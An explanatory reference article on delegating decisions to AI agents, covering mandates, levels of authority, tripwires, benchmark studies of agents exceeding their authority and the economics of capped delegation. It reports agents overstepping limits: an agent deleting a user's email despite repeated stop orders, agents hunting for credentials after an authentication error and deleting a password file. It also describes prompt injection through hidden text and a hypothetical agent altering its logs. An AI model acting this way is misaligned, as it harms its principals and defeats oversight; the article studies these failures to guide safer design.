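# Delegating decisions to AI systems: mandates, tripwires and escalation rules

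## What delegating a decision to an AI system means

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, databases or payments. Companies and individuals now let agents spend money, change records and send messages without asking first. The person or organisation an agent works for is its principal, a term from the law of agency. A principal delegates a decision by letting the agent make a choice the principal would otherwise have made. The practical problem is keeping the agent within what the principal agreed to.

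Summer Yue ran into that problem in February 2026. Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she recalled asking it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and telling it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting. Her screenshots show that she asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, wrote "Do not do that" a minute later, and sent two more orders to stop by 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent was running commands to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

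Goldman's (2026) *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* reported that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was far bigger. An agent can hold only so much text at once in its context window, and when the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents. Yue explained that her instruction to wait was lost in this "compaction", which Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compared to the loss of detail when a photograph is saved as a JPEG.

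The ignored stop messages have a separate explanation. According to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, another user told Yue that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. She had tried several phrasings, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", but never that word alone. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added both of those phrases to the ones that halt the agent.

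Nearly all of this comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer's writer acknowledged that the episode might not be real. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, and the command visible in the screenshot excluded recent mail. The amount deleted matters to Yue, but it matters less to the question of what went wrong, because deleting even one newsletter would have gone beyond what she asked for.

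### Ability, permission and authority

OpenClaw was able to delete mail, and the software around it let the deletions through, but Yue had not authorised them. People blur these three facts when they say "it can delete email", and much of the work of setting limits on an agent is keeping them separate.

An AI system's ability comes from its model and tools, while its permission is what the settings of the surrounding software technically let it do. According to a May 2026 version of OpenClaw's security documentation, the default for a single trusted user lets the agent run commands on the host machine with no approval prompt. The developers describe this as a deliberate choice for convenience. Yue has not published her settings, so whether she was using the default is unknown. The documentation describes guardrails written into a system's prompt, the kind of safeguard she was relying on,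 as "soft guidance only" and says hard enforcement has to come from elsewhere, such as limits on tools or approval prompts imposed by the software itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, likewise concluded from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily amount to an enforced boundary.

Afterwards, in its reply to Yue, the agent wrote, "I violated it. You're right to be upset," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. It then saved her request in a memory file as a permanent rule. Text in that file survives compaction, so this fixes the forgetting. But the rule is still only text for the model to read, and adding it doesn't change the agent's permission to delete.

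The remaining element, authority, comes from the principal. A mandate is the written statement of what an AI system may decide or do on its own, within which limits and for how long. In an invented example, a retailer uses an agent to handle about 60 refunds a day, averaging $50 each, or about $3,000 a day. The agent can fill in a refund form for any amount, but its permission is limited to $500, the most the payment software accepts. Its mandate covers refunds up to $100 and requires it to pass anything larger to a member of staff. If the agent refunds $180 for a broken lamp, the payment goes through and the customer may well deserve the full amount, but the agent has exceeded its authority.

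Overstepping means taking an action the principal did not authorise, whether or not it causes harm. An authorised action that causes harm is therefore not overstepping. If the refund agent pays $40 on a claim that satisfies every rule in the mandate but later turns out to be fraudulent, it has made a bad decision that it was authorised to make. The retailer will want fewer such decisions, but restricting the agent's authority is not obviously the right solution.

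*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for counting unauthorized actions even when they are harmless, using an example very close to Yue's. Emily asks an agent which messages in her work inbox could go. It returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails, all of them junk. Although she lost nothing she wanted, she has lost some control over her inbox and some reason to trust the agent, and at work she may have to answer for what it does in her name. Even if she is happy with the result, she has grounds for complaint, because she found out that the emails were junk only by checking after they had gone. The agent would still pass a test that scores only outcomes.

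To measure overstepping separately from harm, Zhang and colleagues wrote an "authorization contract" (*I*, *C*, *O*) for each test task. *I* is the instruction. *C* is a set of completion criteria, and a run counts as complete if it meets at least one of them. *O* is a set of actions outside the assignment, and a run counts as overstepping if the agent performs at least one of them. The researchers judge each run against *C* and *O* independently, so an agent can both complete the task and overstep. In one task, the principal asks for help with a code error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code to the forum from the principal's account, then reports the correct fix. Agents overstepped in about a fifth of the runs.

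A written mandate sets out in advance what an agent may do. Ordinary instructions leave some of this open, because people don't list everything they are not asking for. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about Anthropic's coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In such cases, Anthropic's engineers treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This rule is safer, but it also stops the agent from taking steps that most people would have approved. A written mandate can still be ambiguous, but it lets people argue about what is authorised before the agent acts.

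A signed mandate also records who agreed to what. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, discussed Yue's inbox on the main stage of a technology congress in Barcelona a week or so later. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she uses "accountability laundering" to describe companies that blame the algorithm for a failure. That excuse is harder to make when a signed mandate is on file.

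### Why an agent oversteps

Anthropic's engineers distinguish four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the same four serve for overstepping in general.

The most common in their account is excess initiative. The agent understands the goal and acts to serve it, but goes further than the user would approve. Their internal log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and another that attempted changes to a live production database. The refund agent would do this if it responded to an angry customer by adding a $25 voucher that nobody had authorised. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like good problem-solving. They can even result from tight permissions. One agent in the log hit an authentication error and, without telling the user, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work.

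In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong, typically about how much an action will affect. For example, it might mistake a shared resource for a test copy. The refund agent might run a command to refund one order and instead refund everyone whose parcel was in the same shipment.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, to make the agent act for them. For example, a customer could email the retailer and claim, in white text on a white background, that a manager has approved a $400 refund, and the agent could then pay it.

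Last, the model may have aims of its own. Training might have left the refund agent pursuing high customer ratings instead of following the retailer's instructions, so that it approves weak claims and alters its log to hide them. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they were not seeing this in practice, though they test each model for it. They wrote that in the period of Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have come out since. The remark also covers only one company's systems, so it doesn't establish that AI systems in general are free of the problem.

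Yue's case does not fit neatly into any of these. If compaction removed the instruction to wait, the agent was working from a false picture of its own authority, which makes an honest mistake the nearest fit. But that does not explain why it carried on for minutes while she was telling it to stop. A principal watching from outside often cannot tell which cause is at work, and does not need to at the moment of action, because Anthropic's remedy in all four cases is to block the action, using a separate AI model that reviews what the agent is about to do. The cause matters more afterwards, because a clearer mandate might prevent a case like the voucher but would do little against the white text.

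### Five levels of authority

A mandate also has to fix how much the system may do before a person is involved. Five levels cover most arrangements.

| Level of authority | What a person does | The refund agent at this level (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Decides and acts | Reports that a claim looks valid; a clerk makes the payment |
| Propose for approval | Approves each action before it runs | Fills in the refund form and waits for a clerk to confirm |
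| Act within limits, escalate the rest | Decides the cases outside the limits | Pays claims up to $100 and passes larger ones to staff |
| Act and report | Reads reports and corrects afterwards | Pays every valid claim and sends the manager a daily list |
| Act without routine review | Looks only if something prompts it | Pays every valid claim; nobody checks unless a customer or an auditor complains |

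Managers already had a similar scale in 1974, when the Harvard Business Review published the article reprinted as *Management Time Who's Got the Monkey* (Oncken and Wass, 2021). It describes five degrees of employee initiative. The lowest is waiting to be told what to do, a middle one is recommending an action and carrying it out once the boss approves, and the highest is acting independently and reporting through routine channels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the engineering version to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and compares it with the levels that regulators and carmakers use for automated driving.

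The best-known version for AI agents is *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its numbering differs from the table's. The fourth level, approver, in which the agent consults the user only in specified risky situations, corresponds most closely to the table's middle row. The paper's central claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, applies here too. A very capable agent can be required to ask before every step, and a weak one with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised. A better model alone is therefore no reason to move an agent down the table.

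The level determines how far an error can spread before anyone sees it. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps "becomes chaotic" over twenty of them. If errors are independent, the chance of twenty correct steps in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Approval at every step would catch many of those errors, but the work would have to wait each time. *Who's Got the Monkey?* (2025), a reprint of an article by Oncken and Wass, describes the same delay in an office without computers, where an employee called Smith cannot go ahead until her manager approves her proposal, and knows from experience that it will sit in his briefcase for weeks.

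One agent can have different levels for different kinds of action. In Yan's study, people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, including spending money and deleting things, in effect choosing a level for each. Yue had authorised the second level for deletions, at which the agent proposes an action and then waits. OpenClaw's default settings would have permitted the fifth level.

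The refund agent belongs at the third level, where it pays small claims and escalates the others, meaning that it passes a decision to a person when a stated condition is met. Approving sixty refunds a day would leave a clerk doing much of the work the retailer had hoped to hand over, while a daily list would reach the manager after the money had gone. The retailer can add tripwires in case the limits fail. This reference uses "tripwire" in its organisational sense, for a condition fixed in advance that automatically blocks, pauses or reports the system when met. In AI policy, the word also means a capability threshold at which AI developers promise to pause or add protections, as in Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).

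## How often AI agents exceed their authority

A retailer deciding how closely to watch its refund agent would want to know how often AI agents exceed their authority. Some researchers test agents in situations that tempt them to overstep and count how many do. Others collect accounts of agents that overstepped in real use. Rates in the tests alone range from 0.2% to about 60%, and this wide variation needs explaining before anyone relies on a single figure.

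### AuthorizationBench

AuthorizationBench, from October 2026, covers ten kinds of work, including travel, finance and healthcare. Zhang and colleagues built it from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. They found the cases in news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers, and turned each into a task for an agent to carry out with simulated email, files and other services. They made another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each of the 286 tasks has its own authorization contract, which includes a list of unauthorised actions.

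In every task, the agent can finish the job without exceeding its authority, but no technical barrier stops it from doing so. Each task also includes some pressure to overstep. The permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or someone without authority may make the forbidden action sound reasonable. In 118 tasks the pressure is malicious, as when an outsider has planted a forged approval. The agent can message its principal at any point. The principal is another AI model, instructed to answer questions, refuse anything unauthorised and otherwise stay silent.

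The researchers tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. They ran the models in three frameworks, the software that gives a model tools and returns the results. Running 286 tasks with every combination of model, effort level and framework produced 6,864 runs. Another AI model judged the logs. A person labelled 100 of them without seeing that model's verdicts, and the two agreed about overstepping in 97.

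Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. Among the 24 combinations, the lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's framework, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at the same effort in the same framework. The model mattered more than the framework on average. Average rates ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across models, but only from 18.1% to 19.7% across frameworks. The framework made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

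These figures leave out some oversteps, because the judge looked only for the actions on each task's list and not for other actions the principal would have forbidden. The runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they reveal little about an agent that works for days.

Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and framework. Agents finished within their authority in 75.7% of these runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, about 43% of the agent-and-task pairs would have succeeded all three times (0.757³), but 63.6% did. This suggests that some agents fail repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others. That helps the retailer somewhat, because a trial on its own cases has a fair chance of exposing the ones where an agent fails repeatedly.

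### What made overstepping more or less likely

Agents exceeded their authority about as often in runs they completed (19.1% of 6,327) as in runs they did not (19.7% of 537). In one of the incomplete runs, the principal asked for a quarterly target that was somewhere in the agent's workspace. The agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before completing the task.

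More reasoning did not help overall. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, though some models moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 worsened from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning might help a model notice a limit, or find more things to do on the principal's behalf. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it is evidence against using more reasoning as a general remedy.

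To find out whether agents are more careful when they could do damage, the researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in whether the unauthorised action would directly harm somebody's safety or privacy, which here includes losing money or data. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with such harm and 20.8% without. The gap is statistically significant if every run counts as a separate observation (p = 0.002), but the 24 runs of one scenario are not independent. If each pair counts as one observation, the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all runs in which agents overstepped.

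In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure, agents overstepped their authority more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). This held for all four models and all three frameworks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of their authority. If so, the refund agent may be more likely to give an upset customer an unauthorised voucher than to obey instructions hidden in white text in an email.

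This doesn't mean the retailer can worry less about attackers, because the malicious texts in the benchmark were fixed in advance, whereas a fraudster whose first email fails can write a better one. A successful attacker also chooses what the agent does, and will presumably choose something that costs the retailer more than a $25 voucher.

#### Does asking first keep agents in bounds?

Agents consulted the principal before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. These figures don't prove that agents should consult the principal more often, though that may well be right.

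Zhang and colleagues observed which agents asked, instead of making some ask and forbidding others to. The association remained after they adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and kind of work, but features of the individual task could still account for it. For instance, a limit that is easy to spot might both prompt a question and be easy to respect.

Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't fit the causal reading well. It consulted the principal in about 51% of its runs at high effort and 40% at low effort, yet it overstepped more at high effort.

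In 313 of the overstepping runs, the agent asked the principal a question, but in 214 of these it asked only after its first overstep, too late to prevent it. Including these runs raises the overstepping rate among runs with a question, so asking in time could help more than the headline comparison suggests. However, the simulated principal was always available, knew exactly what it wanted and was instructed never to approve an overstep. A busy manager may be less reliable. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real principals before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking.

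### How the design of a test changes the rate

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine. It used 500 scenarios, none involving an attacker. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like an old leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords to a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the other three files, but Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

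The researchers set traps of this kind in every scenario and used fixed rules to detect when an agent triggered one. Before accepting a scenario, they checked that a scripted cautious agent would trigger fewer of its traps than a scripted reckless one. Over about 7,500 runs, the share in which an agent triggered at least one trap ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the model inside it. These rates are probably somewhat high, because human reviewers who checked a sample of 50 runs confirmed only 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged. The reviewers found no triggered traps that the rules had missed.

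With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to permissions, since OpenHands asks before continuing, whereas the other products let the agent proceed. They ran the tests without the usual permission checks, so the 27.7% rate does not apply to developers who keep those checks on.

The study also tested whether it helps to tell the agent what it may do. Claude Code ran 76 scenarios with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. Removing the passage raised the overstepping rate by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points, depending on the model. With GLM-4.6, the rate rose from zero to 17.1%. The effect nearly vanished in the full set of 500 scenarios, where many other features varied at once. The most and least explicit requests in that set differed by only about three points, which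 is within the range of chance. The paper treats the larger figure as an upper bound for scenarios that are especially sensitive to wording. Stating the limits probably helps, but the improvement may be much smaller than 17 points.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers gives a good idea of how much the measured rate depends on the test. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used software that learned which kinds of scenario made a given agent overstep and ran those more often, whereas the earlier test gave every product the same scenarios. They also added small nudges towards overreach and began counting any file that appeared or disappeared without the user having asked for it. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. This rate is close to AuthorizationBench's only by coincidence, because the two tests use different tasks, models and scoring rules. On the twelve combinations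 of product and model that *SNARE* shares with the earlier test, the average rate more than doubled, from 9.8% to 22.1%. OpenHands had the lowest rate of any product in the earlier test but the highest in *SNARE*, at 36%.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found even higher rates because they set stricter limits. Their limits include unwritten professional norms, so an agent drafting a follow-up email oversteps if it searches a manager's mailbox for background. In most of the oversteps across their 648 tasks, the agent collected more data than the job required. The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without overstepping, so most tasks did not require it.

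In that test, models that completed more tasks also tended to overstep more, which seems to contradict AuthorizationBench's finding that completion and overstepping are unrelated. The weakest models probably explain the difference. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest overstepping rate, 2.9%, but it completed only 27% of its tasks, and an agent that does very little has few chances to overstep. AuthorizationBench included no model that weak.

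All three tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its results show how much the rate varies between tests for a single model.

| Test | Software around Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Runs with an overstep |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, fixed scenarios | OpenHands | 1.1% |
| Qu and colleagues, fixed scenarios | Claude Code | 27.7% |
| Qu and colleagues, scenarios chosen to provoke | OpenHands | 42.8% |
| Qu and colleagues, scenarios chosen to provoke | Claude Code | 19.6% |
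| Cao and colleagues, tight limits on data | Basic tool calls only | 57.1% |

OpenHands looks like the product to choose in the first test and one to avoid in the second, so even the ranking of products can depend on what the testers tempt the agents to do and what they count. Comparisons within one test are still more informative than the absolute rates.

### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit posts to study whether people run into the same trouble in their own work, which tests cannot establish. A language model searched 163,487 posts from eight forums, dated between January 2025 and June 2026, for complaints about how an agent had carried out delegated work. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In 498 of these failures, the agent had acted outside the task. In 276 it had taken a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it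 had asked when it should have proceeded. The most common complaint, with 1,017 instances, was about agents that kept running without making progress.

These categories don't match overstepping exactly. In another 863 failures, an agent ignored an explicit instruction, and some of those would also count as overstepping, such as deleting a file after the user had said to leave it alone.

In these counts, asking too little is more than three times as common as asking too much, but the counts probably understate needless questions because people post about what upsets them. The 73 experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues rated needless questions among the least serious failures. Someone whose agent has wiped a database is more likely to post about it than someone whose agent asked one question too many.

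The survey also provided a check on the Reddit counts by asking participants whether they had experienced the failures described in short scenarios. The most widely experienced failures were not the ones most often reported on Reddit, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, too few for a reliable estimate of how common each failure is, but the result suggests that the number of complaints is a poor measure of frequency. Participants also tended to expect the most serious failures, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice, so an agent that has attracted no complaints may still have exceeded its authority.

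*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026, drawn from two public databases of AI incidents, into 12 overlapping categories. The largest, with 261 incidents, is boundary violation, in which a system goes beyond what the user asked. In one of these, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

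That is a clear overstep, but many readers would not count every incident in the category as an agent exceeding its authority. In 170 of the 261 incidents, the user was involved at each step, and the system was sometimes a chatbot or an image generator. One student asked for a more professional headshot and got a picture with lighter skin and blue eyes. Only the other 91 involved a system that took the lead and acted between human contributions.

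Boundary violations made up about 38% of the incidents at both levels of autonomy (170 of 453 and 91 of 242). This does not mean that giving an agent more freedom is harmless, because Wang and colleagues included only cases in which something went wrong, and neither database records how many tasks passed without incident. They explicitly decline to draw conclusions about how common each failure is. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw the problem but had no time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy, which fits what one would expect of a faster, less supervised system.

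### From these counts to a rate in ordinary use

To predict how often its own agent will overstep, the retailer has to know how often the agent will face a tempting case. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that one refund in twenty is as tempting as a task in AuthorizationBench and that the agent never oversteps on the others. With 60 refunds a day, it would face three tempting cases a day and, at a rate of 19.2%, overstep about four times a week. Applying the same rate to every refund would give about eighty times a week. The two estimates differ only in the assumed share of tempting refunds, which depends on the retailer's customers and can't be measured by a benchmark.

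Incident reports can't show how often agents exceed their authority either, because they leave out nearly all the work that went well, along with harmless oversteps like the deleted junk in Emily's inbox, which seldom make the news. They are still good evidence that a failure happens outside the laboratory, and they often contain details that no tester would have thought of.

Surveys by companies that sell security products for agents are weak evidence of how often agents exceed their authority. If a survey asks firms whether an agent has ever exceeded its permissions, a firm where this happened once in a million actions is counted the same as a firm where it happens every day. Respondents also have to decide what counts as exceeding permissions, and the seller has an interest in a high number.

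Logs of ordinary sessions are more promising because they include the uneventful ones. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real coding sessions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), another collection of real sessions, an AI model gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of 50 or more. Among the 50 worst sessions, one of the most common problems was that agents did work unrelated to the request. But success is the wrong measure of whether agents exceed their authority, because agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped just as often when they completed the task as when they didn't.

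Logs also seldom record what the user would have allowed, so researchers must judge each action against unwritten limits. The retailer, however, has a written mandate and can check a random sample of its agent's refunds against it.

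## Which decisions to hand over

The retailer can choose which decisions its agent makes, even though it can't predict how often the agent will overstep. It should consider one kind of decision at a time, because most jobs mix decisions that are safe to delegate with others that are not. For example, a customer service clerk sorts complaints, pays refunds and occasionally deals with customers who threaten to sue, and an agent that sorts complaints well may still be a poor choice for handling those threats.

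### Five questions about each decision

A mistaken decision does less harm if the retailer can undo it once somebody notices the mistake. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models act or ask, includes two scenarios that differ only in whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. The test has 48 such pairs, which vary either reversibility or how serious a mistake would be, and a model that takes these features into account should act less often in the riskier scenario. Some decisions that look reversible are hard to undo in practice. For example, the retailer can ask a customer to send back a mistaken refund, but many customers won't.

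The worst loss may be much larger than the average one. The average refund is $50, but an agent that oversteps its mandate could pay out $500, the most its permission allows. The retailer should therefore work out the worst loss from the permission, not the mandate.

A result that is easy to check requires little trust in whoever produced it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives mathematical proofs as an example of work that a principal can check automatically, and open-ended research as work that needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. Refunds fall in between. Comparing the amount with the order takes seconds, but finding out whether a lamp arrived broken may take a phone call.

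Even a low-stakes decision may be unsuitable to hand over if nobody can check the result. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) places consumer decisions on a scale from those a person should make to those an agent could make alone. It leaves "What should I watch tonight?" to the person, although little depends on the answer, because people struggle to specify what they want from a film and an agent can't verify that it chose well.

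Writing rules for a decision is more worthwhile when the decision comes up often, and staff can also learn sooner how reliable the agent is. If a retailer's staff check 300 of the agent's refund decisions and find no errors, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At 60 refunds a day, it would have 300 cases in five days, whereas at two legal claims a year it would need 150 years.

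But frequent decisions also let one error repeat across thousands of cases. An agent that misreads the returns policy may affect every customer, not just the few that a single clerk would serve. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the retailer's 1,800 monthly refunds are wrong and that each wrong refund costs $50. If the errors are independent, the retailer loses about $1,800 a month, and usually between $1,200 and $2,400. Now suppose instead that each month there is a 2% chance of a misreading that makes every refund wrong. The retailer loses nothing in most months and $90,000 in about one in fifty. The average loss is the same, but a small firm might not survive the bad month. A $100 limit wouldn't prevent it, because each wrong refund is an ordinary size. A clerk who checked a handful of refunds every day would probably notice on the first day, after a loss of about $3,000.

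Here is how the questions might apply to five decisions at the retailer. All the details are invented.

| Decision | Can it be undone? | Worst loss | Cheap to check? | How often? | Could one error repeat? | Level of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag a complaint by topic | Yes | Small, unless it hides a safety problem | Yes | 200 a day | Yes | Act and report |
| Pay a refund | Only if the customer returns the money | $500 | Partly | 60 a day | Yes | Act within limits, escalate the rest |
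| Change a price on the website | The price can, but perhaps not the sales | Tens of thousands of dollars | Yes | 20 a week | Yes, for every buyer | Propose for approval |
| Close an account for suspected fraud | Yes, but the customer may not come back | A good customer and a formal complaint | No | 5 a week | Yes | Propose for approval |
| Settle a legal claim | No | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | No | 2 a year | Unlikely | Advise |

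Tagging needs some review, even though anyone can change a tag. If the agent files every report of an overheating lamp under "delivery", the retailer may go on selling a dangerous product. A weekly report with a sample of complaints would expose this with little effort. The fifth level, acting without routine review, suits decisions whose errors do little harm and get noticed without a review. Choosing the size of a box is one example, because the packer will see that the lamp doesn't fit and get another box.

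It would be a mistake to score each answer and add up the scores, because one very bad answer can outweigh several good ones. For example, price changes are easy to check and the retailer makes plenty of them, which both count in favour of delegation. But if the agent lists a $180 lamp at $18 and 300 people buy it overnight, the retailer has to lose $48,600 or cancel 300 orders. The retailer can guard against this by having a clerk approve each price, which takes only a few seconds.

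These levels are judgments, and sensible people will draw the lines differently. Three computer science students labeled the 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench*, which treats their labels as an informed reference point, not as the truth. The test also separates asking for approval from requesting a missing fact, because the two call for different fixes. If the refund agent keeps stopping because it can't see the courier's delivery records, it needs access to those records, since more authority would only let it guess.

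### How much discretion to give

Once the retailer has chosen to delegate refunds, it must decide how much freedom to give the agent. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s, when Bengt Holmström modelled a principal whose agent knows more but wants something slightly different. In his model, the principal can't use payments to change what the agent wants, so it can only restrict the agent's choices.

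*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes the standard version. The right choice, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows *x* but prefers *x* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The principal knows *b* but not *x*, and its loss is the squared difference between the actual choice and *x*. For the retailer, 0 to 1 could represent refunds from $0 to $100, and a bias of 0.1 would mean the agent wants to pay every customer $10 too much.

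If the principal doesn't delegate, its best choice is 1/2, and its expected loss is the variance of *x*, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates without restriction, the agent chooses *x* + *b*, so the loss is always *b*².

Now suppose that the principal sets a cap, *c*, and lets the agent choose anything up to it. When *x* is below *c* − *b*, the agent gets the choice it prefers, at a loss of *b*². When *x* is higher, the agent chooses *c*, at a loss of (*c* − *x*)². Averaging over all values of *x* gives the expected loss:

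*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + ((1 − *c*)³ + *b*³)/3

The first term covers the cases where the cap makes no difference, and the second is the integral of (*c* − *x*)² from *c* − *b* to 1. The derivative with respect to *c*, *b*² − (1 − *c*)², is negative when *c* is below 1 − *b* and positive above that, until the cap is so high that it never matters. The best cap is therefore 1 − *b*. Substituting this into the formula gives *b*²(1 − 2*b*) + (2/3)*b*³, which simplifies to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

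With a cap of 1 − *b*, the agent hits the cap whenever *x* is between 1 − 2*b* and 1. The average of *x* over that range is also 1 − *b*, so the best cap equals the principal's own best guess of *x* when the cap applies.

The derivation works for values of *b* up to 1/2. The table compares the expected losses for three of them.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with no cap | Loss with no delegation |
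|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, almost all the benefit comes from delegating rather than from the cap. The typical error (the square root of the expected loss) is about $29 if the retailer pays everyone $50, $10 if the agent chooses freely, and $9.31 if the retailer caps refunds at $90. The cap is essential with a bias of 0.3, or any bias between about 0.29 and 0.5, because an unrestricted agent would do worse than no agent. At 0.5, delegating has no benefit, because the agent always wants at least 0.5 and so always chooses the cap, which is what the principal would have chosen alone.

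Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that no other fixed set of permitted choices does better than a cap in this model. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that adding chance doesn't help either. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek found more general conditions under which the principal should permit an unbroken range of choices, and showed that these hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

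The result depends on how the right choices are distributed. In an example adapted from *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026), the right refund is equally likely to be $40 or $90, and the agent wants to pay $10 more than the right amount. A cap of $90 gets the large refunds right but lets the agent pay $50 on the small ones. If the retailer permits only $40 and $90, the agent picks the right amount every time, because the $50 it wants to pay on a small refund is closer to $40 than to $90. A list of permitted amounts can therefore work better than a cap when most cases fall into a few standard types.

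Anesi and Seidmann find something similar when there are only a few equally likely cases. The principal should then forbid some choices in between, so that the agent can't compromise. Their example is a jury whose members suspect murder but can't agree on it. The judge tells them not to convict of a lesser offence that they know the defendant didn't commit. As the number of possible cases grows, the best rule approaches Holmström's cap.

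Anesi and Seidmann also show that a more expert agent isn't always better for the principal. When the agent's bias is moderate, the principal would do better with an agent that couldn't tell certain cases apart, because a biased expert can use its extra knowledge for its own ends. The retailer should find out what a more capable model tends to favour before giving it more freedom.

### Where the theory does not fit AI systems

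In Holmström's model, a customer who should get $97 gets $90 and cannot appeal. The retailer's agent can pass the case to a person, so a tight limit takes up staff time rather than leaving the customer with an unfair refund. This difference is a good reason not to copy the formula directly into a mandate.

A harder problem is that the retailer doesn't know its agent's bias. It can estimate the bias by comparing a sample of refunds with what a careful clerk would have paid, but the estimate may be wrong, and too tight a cap can cancel the benefit of having one. Suppose the true bias is 0.1 but the retailer sets the cap at 0.8, the right level for a bias of 0.2. The expected loss is then exactly 0.01, the same as with no cap, and an even tighter cap would be worse than none.

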